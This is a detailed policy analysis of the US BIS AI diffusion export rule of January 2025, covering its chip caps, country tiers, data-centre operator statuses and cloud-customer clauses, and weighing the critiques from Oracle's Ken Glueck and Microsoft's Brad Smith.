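# Microsoft's Brad Smith, Oracle's Ken Glueck and the 2025 AI diffusion rule

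## What the rule required of chip sellers and cloud companies

The AI diffusion rule, a US export regulation issued in January 2025, set how many advanced AI chips companies could send abroad, to whom and on what terms. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the database and cloud company Oracle, wanted the government to withdraw it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wanted to keep the rule's security conditions but drop its quantity limits. Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at the chip designer Nvidia, rejected the rule outright.

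The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when issued and is opened to public comment afterwards. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

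### Why a control on China became a control on the world

The United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China since 7 October 2022, and BIS updated the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that a leading reason for the controls was China's use of AI to modernise its armed forces and run surveillance.

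Chinese companies could get around chip export controls by buying elsewhere. Gibson Dunn quotes BIS as finding that they had used "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to buy the chips. Diversion is the trade's term for moving controlled chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. Chinese companies could also rent chips through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer uses a cloud company's chips over the internet without owning them, so no chips cross a border. BIS said in 2023 that it was "concerned" about China doing this, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* interprets that remark as an admission that the chip controls did not then cover cloud rental.

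Besides smuggling, officials feared that companies would build the largest training centres wherever power and money were plentiful. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that "it is essential that we do not offshore this critical technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as saying that the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries.

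Both fears rested on a judgement about what advanced models could do. The preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites intelligence assessments that such models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides protocols and troubleshooting advice to someone who could not otherwise produce a weapon. The preamble also describes large benefits for health care and education when "validated entities" run these models under secure conditions.

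These reasons call for different measures, and the rule included both kinds. Vetting buyers and auditing data centres helps prevent chips from being diverted. Limiting what a fully vetted American company may build abroad does much less to stop smuggling, and makes sense mainly as a way to keep AI training in the United States.

### Licences, tiers and caps

The rule required a licence from BIS to export the most powerful class of AI chip, or a computer containing such chips, to any country. The requirement also covered chips made outside the United States if their makers had used American technology, as nearly all did. The rule then relaxed much of this through exceptions and promises about how BIS would treat applications. How far it did so for a given buyer depended on where the buyer was and, just as much, on where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

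The rule gave its most favourable terms to eighteen partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Most commentators called these eighteen and the United States Tier One, a name the rule did not use. Companies both located and headquartered there could receive chips in any quantity without a licence. The buyer first had to sign a certificate, which included a promise about cloud customers, so the White House slightly overstated the case when it said that "no restrictions" applied to these sales.

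Tier Three covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would presumptively deny any application for an export license to these places, or to companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operated.

Every other country was in Tier Two. Gibson Dunn points out that this middle group included members of NATO and the European Union, Israel and Singapore, as well as countries that US officials had long regarded as smuggling risks. In the US government's view, none of these countries had yet adopted chip controls like those of Tier One countries.

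The rule capped the licensed chips each Tier Two country could receive over 2025 to 2027 at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Tom's Hardware, in *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The H100, the standard AI chip when BIS was drafting the rule, has the same peak speed and therefore the same TPP, so the cap allowed each country about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800).

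BIS would presumptively approve applications until a country reached its cap, after which its policy was to deny them. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward the cap. A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100% by giving Washington assurances, which the White House described as commitments to align on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

None of this applied to small orders. A single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. These chips did not count against the country cap. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell below this limit, especially those from universities and medical institutions, but it gave no figures. The text of the rule, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), added up shipments from all sellers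 and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company. A firm therefore could not increase its allowance by splitting orders among sellers or subsidiaries.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
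| One approved national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS fixed the limits in TPP, so they would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. The country cap would have allowed only 25,000 chips with twice the H100's TPP.

A seller applying for a licence had to include a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, and had to file a separate application for each capped country. The licence would generally last one year. A seller using the small-order exception needed a signed statement from the buyer that it was still under its annual limit. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s.

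### The control on model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. BIS had never controlled them before. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS chose this measure because it considered the amount of computation used in training a reasonable proxy for a model's capability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

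Sending such weights abroad required a licence, which BIS would by default deny to any recipient headquartered outside Tier One. Tier One companies, however, could move weights among their own and each other's data centres without a licence, even into Tier Two countries, if the site met specified security standards. Weights produced abroad fell under the same control if the chips used to produce them relied on American technology.

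Open models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. Every stronger open release would therefore shrink the set of controlled models. BIS had assumed that open models trailed the best closed ones. Within days of the rule's publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that Gibson Dunn judged to challenge key assumptions of the framework. The exemptions also mattered for cloud companies, because their duties towards customers depended on the same entry, 4E091.

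### Approved data-centre operators

The country caps were tight for a company planning a large data centre in Tier Two. The company could avoid them by becoming a validated end user, an operator that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips for such operators did not count against the host country's cap.

Universal status (UVEU) was open only to companies with headquarters in Tier One. One authorisation let the holder build in any country outside Tier Three, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. The price was a set of limits on where the company kept its computing power:

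- An American company could have no more than 50% of its total outside the United States.
- No holder could have more than 25% outside Tier One.
- No holder could have more than 7% in any single Tier Two country.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could place up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in Tier Two countries and up to 70,000 in a single Tier Two country such as Malaysia. Those 70,000 chips would exceed Malaysia's entire country cap. A company with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 there. Because the limits were shares of what a company owned, a company that had reached them had to build more at home before it could place more abroad. Gibson Dunn could find no precedent in US export regulations for a requirement of this kind.

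National status (NVEU) was the route for companies based in Tier Two, though Tier One companies could also apply. It covered one country at a time and set a fixed limit on computing power instead of a percentage. The limit was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, and was set to rise to 5.06 billion TPP in 2027. By then a single approved operator could have held more than six times the country cap. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these limits to stay about a year, or one chip generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models.

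The 50,000-chip cap therefore mainly limited operators that BIS had not vetted. It was less clear whether an operator in a given country could get vetted. One clause said that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an NVEU, but another said that operators based in Tier Two were eligible only if the two governments had an arrangement. If the second clause governed, a company in a country without such an arrangement could not exceed the cap, however good its security.

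The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the same core conditions for both kinds of operator in a supplement to the regulations. Every 1 February and 1 August, they had to report to BIS, facility by facility, which chips they and their parent and subsidiary companies had bought, moved, installed, lost or resold. Their data centres had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. They also had to screen staff, detect tampering with the chips, and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier Three suppliers.

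The conditions included a ban on windows in core server areas. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Controlled model weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used, behind interfaces that limited how fast data could leave. The deadline for the main physical, cyber and personnel standards was 15 January 2026, later than for the rest of the rule.

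### What cloud companies had to ask about their customers

The rule dealt with cloud customers in three places, and each concerned the training of models controlled under 4E091.

The clause with the widest reach was "red flag 28", which the rule added to BIS's know-your-customer (KYC) guidance for exporters. The guidance lists warning signs that should prompt a seller to look more closely at a deal. Red flag 28 applied when a cloud company rented out computing power to help train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, lay outside Tier One. BIS saw a risk that the customer would send the finished weights abroad without a licence, and that the cloud company would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The company therefore "should inquire" whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, it was to apply for a licence or tell the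 customer to do so.

This provision required a cloud company to ask one question of a small class of customers. The National Law Review describes it more strongly, as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an illegal export, which in effect restricted the provider. The threat of liability partly supports that reading, since a cautious lawyer might advise the company to turn the customer away. But the provision did not ban the service or require the company to investigate its other customers.

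Under the second clause, a Tier One company that bought chips without a licence had to certify once that it would not, without prior permission from BIS, rent them to anyone located or headquartered outside Tier One for training controlled models. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. The certificate for small orders contained no promise about cloud customers.

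UVEU and NVEU holders faced a firmer condition. They needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model in a Tier Two country, or to rent out computing power to train one for a company based outside Tier One. The rental restriction applied even to data centres inside the United States. An American cloud company renting chips in Virginia to an Indian laboratory for such a project would have needed permission if it had UVEU status, and would otherwise have faced the question in red flag 28. Holders could still fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) in Tier Two if this used no more than 25% of the computation that went into the original.

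The rule treated running a model differently from training one. Its conditions stated that access to models through a programming interface, and the rental of chips for inference (running an already trained model), "are not prohibited" unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. A Brazilian bank could have rented any number of chips from an American cloud company to run a customer-service model without triggering any of the three clauses. The White House said that the rule still permitted access for general-purpose applications "from telecommunications to banking", even for China and the other countries of concern.

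Only NVEUs had to supply a customer list, first with their application and then in twice-yearly reports. UVEU holders did not have to supply one, but they did have to watch for prohibited uses, including work for Tier Three militaries and surveillance that violated human rights. The rule did not require cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign account holder.

### The separate proposal on customer identification

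That requirement belonged to another rulemaking, which BIS had opened a year earlier with *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was in a different part of the federal code from the diffusion rule and mainly targeted hackers who rent American servers, but the two are easy to confuse because both came from BIS and mention IaaS and the training of AI models. According to National Law Review, the proposal followed from an executive order Trump signed in January 2021 and one Biden signed in October 2023.

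*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), held in AGORA, would have required every US cloud company to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer from any country, the company would have had to verify the customer's identity and collect its name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would have had to do the same for the account's beneficial owners, meaning people who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Companies would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed, certify their programmes to the Commerce Department every year, and make sure that foreign resellers met the same requirements. A company with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption.

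The proposal would also have given cloud companies 15 days to report any deal they knew of with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated amount of computation, the dates of the training run and the security measures protecting the model's weights. The proposal did not require a licence for the training, although a separate power would have let the Commerce Secretary bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries linked to cyberattacks.

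Cloud companies and others objected. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, commenters argued that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the identity checks, and companies that already had safeguards complained about the cost. Akin still expected BIS to issue a final rule.

In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the AI reporting clause, and told officials to review everything done under it. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the order calling for that review. Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, was not the subject of the review. In March 2025, more than a year after the proposal was published, AGORA still listed it as not enacted, and no final rule appears to have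 followed.

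## Ken Glueck and Oracle's case for withdrawing the rule

Ken Glueck published three attacks on the AI diffusion rule on Oracle's website between 19 December 2024 and 4 February 2025. He signed them as an executive vice president and used "we" throughout, so they amount to the company's public position.

Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a Tier Two country, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This would probably have broken the 7% limit on what a universal operator (UVEU) could place in a single Tier Two country. If Oracle had spent the whole sum on controlled chips, it would have needed about $93 billion worth of them worldwide to stay within the limit. The real figure would have been lower, because part of the investment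 would have gone to buildings and power equipment. CSIS thought Oracle could in theory stay within the limit by expanding in Tier One, but this would require large new investments and a change of strategy.

Oracle's foreign data centres also mattered to its customers. In October 2025, five months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule, OpenAI's infrastructure chief called Oracle "our one-stop-shop for any country". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) adds that OpenAI had explored data centres in Norway, which the rule placed in Tier One, and in Argentina and the United Arab Emirates, both in Tier Two.

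### Three posts in seven weeks

The first post, Glueck's *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), concerned a leaked draft of more than 200 pages. Glueck wanted American companies to "flood" the world with AI infrastructure before Chinese companies could. He called the country quotas the worst idea in the draft and the controls on model weights the most absurd. He pointed out that the controls would not apply to the same model if its developer published it, and that someone building a weapon would still need materials and equipment that no model can supply. He cited a RAND study which found that the language models of the time gave no meaningful help to people planning a large biological attack, but he acknowledged that later models might.

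On 5 January 2025, eight days before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, Glueck turned to its effects on cloud companies in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He also named, for the first time, some controls he would support. He complained that companies would have 60 days to comply and no chance to comment. The rule as issued gave them 120 days, and a year for the main security standards, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*. BIS took comments until the day most compliance was due to start, and said the delay gave companies time to study the rule and respond.

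By February Glueck had the final text, 168 pages by his count. BIS had cut the list of favoured partners from 20 to 18 by dropping Poland and Switzerland, and in *America Last?* (2025) Glueck asked what the two had done in the meantime to deserve it. In December he had mocked the choice of Switzerland as a favoured market. CSIS suggests that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement resembled its own, and that officials saw parts of Eastern Europe as a diversion risk. Glueck also objected that Israel and Yemen were in the same tier. They did have the same country cap, but BIS could set extra requirements for national operators (NVEUs) based on each location's risks.

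Glueck's demand had also hardened. In January he wanted BIS to regulate "specific activities of concern", but in February he wanted it to withdraw the whole rule and start again.

### "Three and a half" countries

The rule set a UVEU holder's limit at 25% for Tier Two as a whole and 7% for any one country there. Glueck divided the first limit by the second, got 3.57, and wrote that the limits shrank 143 countries to "three and a half". He concluded that most countries would receive no chips from American companies operating under UVEU status.

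The division gives the number of countries that one operator could fill to the 7% limit, but no operator had to fill any of them. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put 70,000 in each of three countries and another 40,000 elsewhere, or 10,000 in each of 25 countries. Each operator also had its own percentages, so Google's chips would not have counted against Microsoft's limits. Companies without UVEU status could still have brought in chips through licences under the country cap, small orders and NVEU status.

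Those other routes would have been of little use to Oracle if it became a UVEU holder, because the percentages covered every controlled chip owned by a holder and its parent and subsidiary companies. Cloud companies also tend to choose the same places for their cheap power and generous incentives, so several could have filled their limits in a few countries and left little for other countries. Even so, Oracle's difficulty in Malaysia came from the 7% limit alone, not from the division.

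Glueck had a better argument about the use of percentages. A company that installed more chips in the United States could place more abroad, even if the US chips only ran accounting software. His example of gaming chips slightly overstates the problem, since BIS counted only chips powerful enough to fall under its main export control on AI chips. But he was right that 70,000 chips in Malaysia don't become safer when their owner buys more for Texas. The percentages served the rule's other aim of keeping AI computing in the United States and allied countries, which Glueck dismissed as "market allocation".

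### FedRAMP High outside the United States

The rule based its security conditions on FedRAMP High. In February Glueck wrote that no data centre abroad complied with FedRAMP High, because one of its controls, SA-9(5), requires a location under US jurisdiction.

That control concerns the data of US government customers. The 2026 version of FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition* ties the restriction to "all federal customer data", and a data centre in Kuala Lumpur that serves Malaysian banks has none. Glueck had described the restriction correctly a month earlier, when he wrote that FedRAMP High required US locations "for storage of U.S. government data", but by February he had dropped the reference to government data.

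BIS had also chosen looser wording than Glueck implied. The text in AGORA required operators to comply with NIST 800-53, the government's general catalogue of security controls, in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", but did not require FedRAMP authorisation itself. BIS created UVEU status so that companies could build abroad, and a requirement to build on American soil would have made it useless. A cautious auditor might still have asked BIS to confirm in writing that SA-9(5) did not apply, which BIS could have done in a short guidance note.

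Glueck's objection to the expense is stronger. Oracle had been through the FedRAMP High process, and he wrote that thousands of commercial data centres did not meet the standard and had no reason to. He expected the annual audits, staffing rules and access controls to change the economics of building data centres, though he gave no estimate of the cost. He was also right that the conditions would still apply to a UVEU holder in Tier One countries. But an American company that wanted to build only in Germany or Japan could have avoided them by using the licence-free route for Tier One, so long as it kept no controlled model weights there.

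### What the rule did to cloud services

Glueck wrote in January that the rule would regulate "nearly all commercial cloud computing globally for the first time in history". Much of cloud computing runs on ordinary processors, which the rule did not regulate. The rule also let companies run models for their customers, so almost all of the bank fraud checks, hospital systems and customer-service software that Glueck listed as harmless uses would have remained lawful without new permission.

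The limits on chip supply, though, applied regardless of how the chips were used. A chip for a Brazilian hospital counted towards a UVEU holder's 7% limit just as much as a chip for a training laboratory. Glueck exaggerated the rule's effect on cloud services, but he had a fair complaint about its effect on the hardware they need.

He also asked whether replacing old chips would use up a country's cap, and the final text in AGORA is muddled on this. BIS described the cap as a limit on installed computing power, but planned to measure it by adding up the licences it had issued since 2025, and did not say it would subtract chips that owners had retired. For NVEU holders, it said explicitly that lost, broken or resold chips did not count.

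As for "the first time in history", BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The diffusion rule did not overturn that position, but it made some chip buyers accept conditions on renting out their chips, which was a real step towards regulating the cloud.

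### Mario's Law and the Chinese alternative

Glueck's warning about China depended on what he called "Mario's Law", named for video games because AI chips descend from the graphics processors (GPUs) made for them. He argued in December that a buyer who cannot get the best GPUs can match their performance by "simply adding more" weaker ones, since developers can split an AI model's arithmetic across many GPUs. He predicted that countries facing American quotas would turn to Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, with Beijing subsidising the price, just as African countries had bought their telephone networks from Huawei.

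This could happen only if weaker chips were good enough for the work at an acceptable cost, and if China had enough of them to sell.

He was partly right about performance. In early 2025 CSIS put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, so a buyer would need between 56,000 and 80,000 Ascends to match 10,000 Blackwells. Training would take even more, because chips working on one model must keep exchanging results, which takes more time in a larger cluster. The buyer would also pay for extra buildings, cables, switches and electricity. Even if an Ascend drew only a third of the power of a Blackwell, the larger cluster would use about two to three times as much electricity. Mario's Law works better for running models than for training them, because a company can send separate requests to separate groups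 of chips.

Glueck saw R1, which DeepSeek had trained on less powerful hardware, as confirmation of his law. But CSIS points out that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800s. R1 is good evidence that clever engineering can make up for weaker chips, but it is no evidence that China could supply such chips to the rest of the world.

Supply was the weakest part of the prediction. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. By then, American laboratories and cloud companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them much more powerful. CSIS expected China to keep its limited output for its own needs. Even Chinese developers had shown little enthusiasm for Huawei's chips. Among 263 AI models whose hardware the research group Epoch AI could identify, only two used Ascends. Huawei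 had won its telephone customers with low prices and state finance, but it also had plenty of equipment to sell them, and subsidies could not make up for a shortage of chips.

Glueck's posts support conflicting views of chip controls. In December he wrote that controlling GPUs "makes no sense" if buyers can compensate by adding weaker ones. In February he credited existing American controls with having "helped to confound" China's attempt to make advanced chips without the West. If those controls had worked, Chinese manufacturers would have struggled to supply 143 more countries.

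One reply from the rule's defenders to the fear of losing the world market was that most of that market was in Tier One countries. The United States had more than half of AI data-centre capacity, and all the Tier One countries together had more than three quarters. These figures, which CSIS takes from SemiAnalysis, are hard to reconcile with Glueck's claim in January that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80%. CSIS nevertheless thought the reply grossly understated the harm to countries with big plans, such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia.

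The other reply was that countries short of chips would rent computing power from American cloud companies, and would then find it expensive to move their data and software elsewhere. Oracle might have gained customers this way. Glueck answered that American cloud companies did not need the help.

CSIS shared some of Glueck's worry about the longer term. It expected Tier Two countries to resent their dependence on Washington, invest in their own mid-range chips and build on open Chinese models. It also warned that China might eventually close much of the hardware gap.

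BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody found out what the capped countries would have done. Later events give indirect evidence against a quick Chinese takeover. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Chinese companies would have less reason to look abroad for American chips if Huawei could meet their needs at home.

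### The controls Glueck would accept

In January Glueck said the United States "must" control two uses of AI abroad: designing weapons of mass destruction and developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He suggested that BIS list restricted users of very large numbers of chips. He also wanted the government to find out what the largest data centres were for, who controlled them and who their customers were, and to regulate only the cases that gave cause for concern. In February he added that BIS should publish a proposed rule and consult the industry before anything took effect. He thought the matter could wait 90 days.

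Glueck's position here was closer to the rule than his tone suggests, since the rule's clauses on cloud customers also dealt with the training of the most powerful closed models. But his threshold was much higher. He had in mind data centres with "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", whereas CSIS estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 chips less powerful than the H100. He also didn't explain how anyone would recognise a model with the potential to become AGI, while BIS had at least set a specific threshold of 10^26 operations.

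Glueck thought that little regulation would be enough because cloud companies already monitor their chips, which they own and customers use only remotely. "We know exactly where these GPUs are and how they are being used," he wrote. He said that many chips also run "on rails", tied to one service such as payroll software, and cannot be used for anything else. In January he had called fears of diversion "unfounded" and said that the largest clusters use too much power to be hidden.

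A cloud company knows where its chips are, but how much it knows about their use depends on what it sells. If it runs its own payroll software on them, it knows what they are doing. If it rents out bare computing power, it can see how much a customer uses but may know little about the customer's work or ultimate owner. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, Chinese companies used American chips without anyone moving them, and knowing the chips' location would not have revealed this. Megaspeed is not an American cloud company, so the case does not contradict Glueck's narrower claim that nobody could secretly divert large numbers of chips from American providers. But it does count against his broader claim that tight control of supply chains made the whole concern unfounded.

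If cloud companies already know all this, they should be able to report it to BIS twice a year without much trouble. But in December Glueck had described the reporting and other duties as huge burdens that were probably "impossible to implement".

None of Glueck's posts discusses BIS's separate 2024 proposal on customer identification, but his remark about learning who uses the largest data centres suggests that he would accept a much narrower check. The software trade association BSA took a similar view in its comments on that proposal, supporting know-your-customer requirements if the government aimed them at the most capable models.

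Glueck returned to the subject in June 2026, when Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate the use of controlled chips over the internet, and the House had approved it in January by 369 votes to 22, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In *How we win* (2026), Glueck wrote that the Senate version would ban all cloud services to Chinese customers and to any other customer employing a Chinese national. He said this would shut American companies out of 30 to 45% of the world market, but gave no source for that range. The House bill, at least, contained no such ban. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that it would allow controls on remote access where the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The unofficial site Congress.wiki also summarises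 the Senate version as a grant of authority. Glueck was describing the broadest use BIS might make of such a power.

Glueck repeated the comparison with Huawei's telephone networks, again without figures for Chinese sales of AI chips abroad, and now put the American lead in chips and models at "months, not years". The only controls he now accepted were those that kept the most advanced capabilities from hostile countries' armed forces and intelligence services, sanctioned organisations and "diversion networks". He had dropped frontier models and giant clusters from his earlier list and added diversion, which he had once dismissed.

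BIS went further in November 2026 and began to require a licence when a party to an export knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another Tier Three country. Wiley gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Glueck had asked BIS in January 2025 to single out particular users, but he had in mind clusters hundreds of times larger.

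## Brad Smith and Microsoft's case for security conditions without caps

More than a year and a half before BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, Microsoft wanted the US government to license AI data centres. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Brad Smith, supported a new regulator that would license the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for such licences in Congress the week before the paper came out. Microsoft thought the government could enforce the model licences only if it also licensed the data centres where companies train and run the models, which Microsoft called "an effective control point".

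Microsoft proposed that data centre operators meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and perhaps show that they complied with export controls. Developers of powerful models would have to "know the cloud", meaning they could use only licensed data centres. Operators would have to know their customers, at least for sensitive uses. Microsoft took this idea from the know-your-customer rules for banks, which must also watch for suspicious transactions. It also suggested that operators report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

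Smith repeated the proposal to a Senate subcommittee that September. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he said the licences and "a new generation of export controls" could help keep frontier models away from adversaries.

The diffusion rule's security conditions resembled Microsoft's licensing plan. BIS would vet operators, set physical and cyber standards for their sites, and control who could train the largest models there. Microsoft had asked for less extensive customer checks than BIS proposed in January 2024, when the agency wanted cloud companies to identify every foreign account holder. Microsoft's plan set no limit on how many chips an operator could put in a country.

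### What Smith would keep and what he would drop

Smith set out his position on the rule in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February 2025. He wanted to keep the requirements that advanced chips go to certified, secure data centres and that operators prevent diversion and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so it could approve applications faster and catch more smugglers.

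Smith wanted the government to remove the caps and to stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. He named nine where Microsoft and other American companies had already built: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

The tiers were harder to remove than Smith suggested, because they also determined when an approved operator needed permission to rent out computing power for training a controlled model. If India moved to the first tier, an operator could rent to an Indian laboratory without permission. If every second-tier country moved up, the restriction would cover only customers from China and the other embargoed countries. Smith may have wanted this, since he spoke only of adversaries, but it would have been much weaker than the rule's restriction, and he did not say which version he meant to keep.

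Smith's request for resources is only two sentences long, but it is also important because his proposal would remove the caps. A cap limits the damage if BIS approves an operator that later proves careless or dishonest. Without one, BIS would have to rely on its vetting and on the operators' reports and audits. Smith did not estimate how many more officials this would require.

### Customer confidence

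Glueck had argued that the caps would leave most countries with no American chips. Smith made a more modest argument, which I think is harder to dismiss.

Smith wrote that customers need to be confident they can get enough computing power in the future, and that those in Tier Two countries had begun to worry. A cap can cause this worry before anyone reaches it. For example, a Polish bank choosing a cloud company for the next ten years cares about supply in 2030, but BIS had set the country caps only up to 2027.

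Smith had been in Warsaw the week before to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's Polish data centres with the prime minister, Donald Tusk. He wrote that the project would use electrical generators made in Indiana, and that the rule left Polish leaders asking why they were in the second tier while Washington pressed Europe to buy more American goods. The example supports his point about resentment better than his point about lost business, because Microsoft was expanding in Poland anyway. Smith named no customer that had cancelled or delayed an order.

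He also warned that China could spread its AI abroad as it had spread its 5G telephone equipment. Smith (2025) said in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, that Western companies such as Ericsson and Nokia had set the early standards for telephone networks, but that many countries came to depend on Huawei's equipment after the company invested heavily and Beijing subsidised its sales. He expected the same with AI because a country that standardises on one supplier's platform tends to stay with it.

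The comparison has the same weakness as Glueck's, because China was short of AI chips to sell. Smith himself said China was offering developing countries "scarce" chips, and he told the senators that Beijing would struggle to match American private investment. The tendency to stay with one supplier would also have protected Microsoft, which already had customers in many of the capped countries. Smith's warning is more convincing for countries that had not yet chosen a supplier, and over a longer period than the rule's three years of caps.

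### How much room Microsoft had under the limits

Smith wrote in February that Microsoft would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. In his May testimony, he gave the period as Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends in June.

These figures show only roughly how close Microsoft was to the 50% limit on computing power abroad. The $80 billion also paid for land, electricity and cooling, and the limit covered all the computing power a company owned, including chips from earlier years. But Smith wrote that "the solid majority of our computing power will remain in the United States", so the limit would probably not have constrained Microsoft.

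The limits on Tier Two were tighter. If computing power had been proportional to spending, Microsoft could have put $20 billion (25%) of the $80 billion in Tier Two countries, and $5.6 billion (7%) in any one of them. The Polish expansion came to less than 1% of the year's spending. The 25% limit may have been more of a problem than the 7% limit, because Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, but Smith did not say how much of it was in Tier Two.

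Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7% limit. Microsoft was large enough to invest far more in one country without exceeding it. This may be why Glueck wrote about the rule's numerical limits while Smith wrote about his customers' fears.

### Where companies train frontier models

Smith's February post did not address the Biden administration's wish to keep the largest training centres in the United States and closely allied countries. Security conditions do little for this aim because they do not change where a data centre is. Even if a data centre in Abu Dhabi is well guarded, the host government controls the land and power supply and can put pressure on the owner in ways that guards and audits would not prevent.

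The caps were also poorly suited to this purpose. A country's full allowance of 50,000 H100s, running together at 35% of their peak speed, could have reached the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over two months. The obstacle was the requirement that approved operators get permission from BIS before training a controlled model in a Tier Two country. If Smith meant to keep that requirement, his version would have addressed much of the concern.

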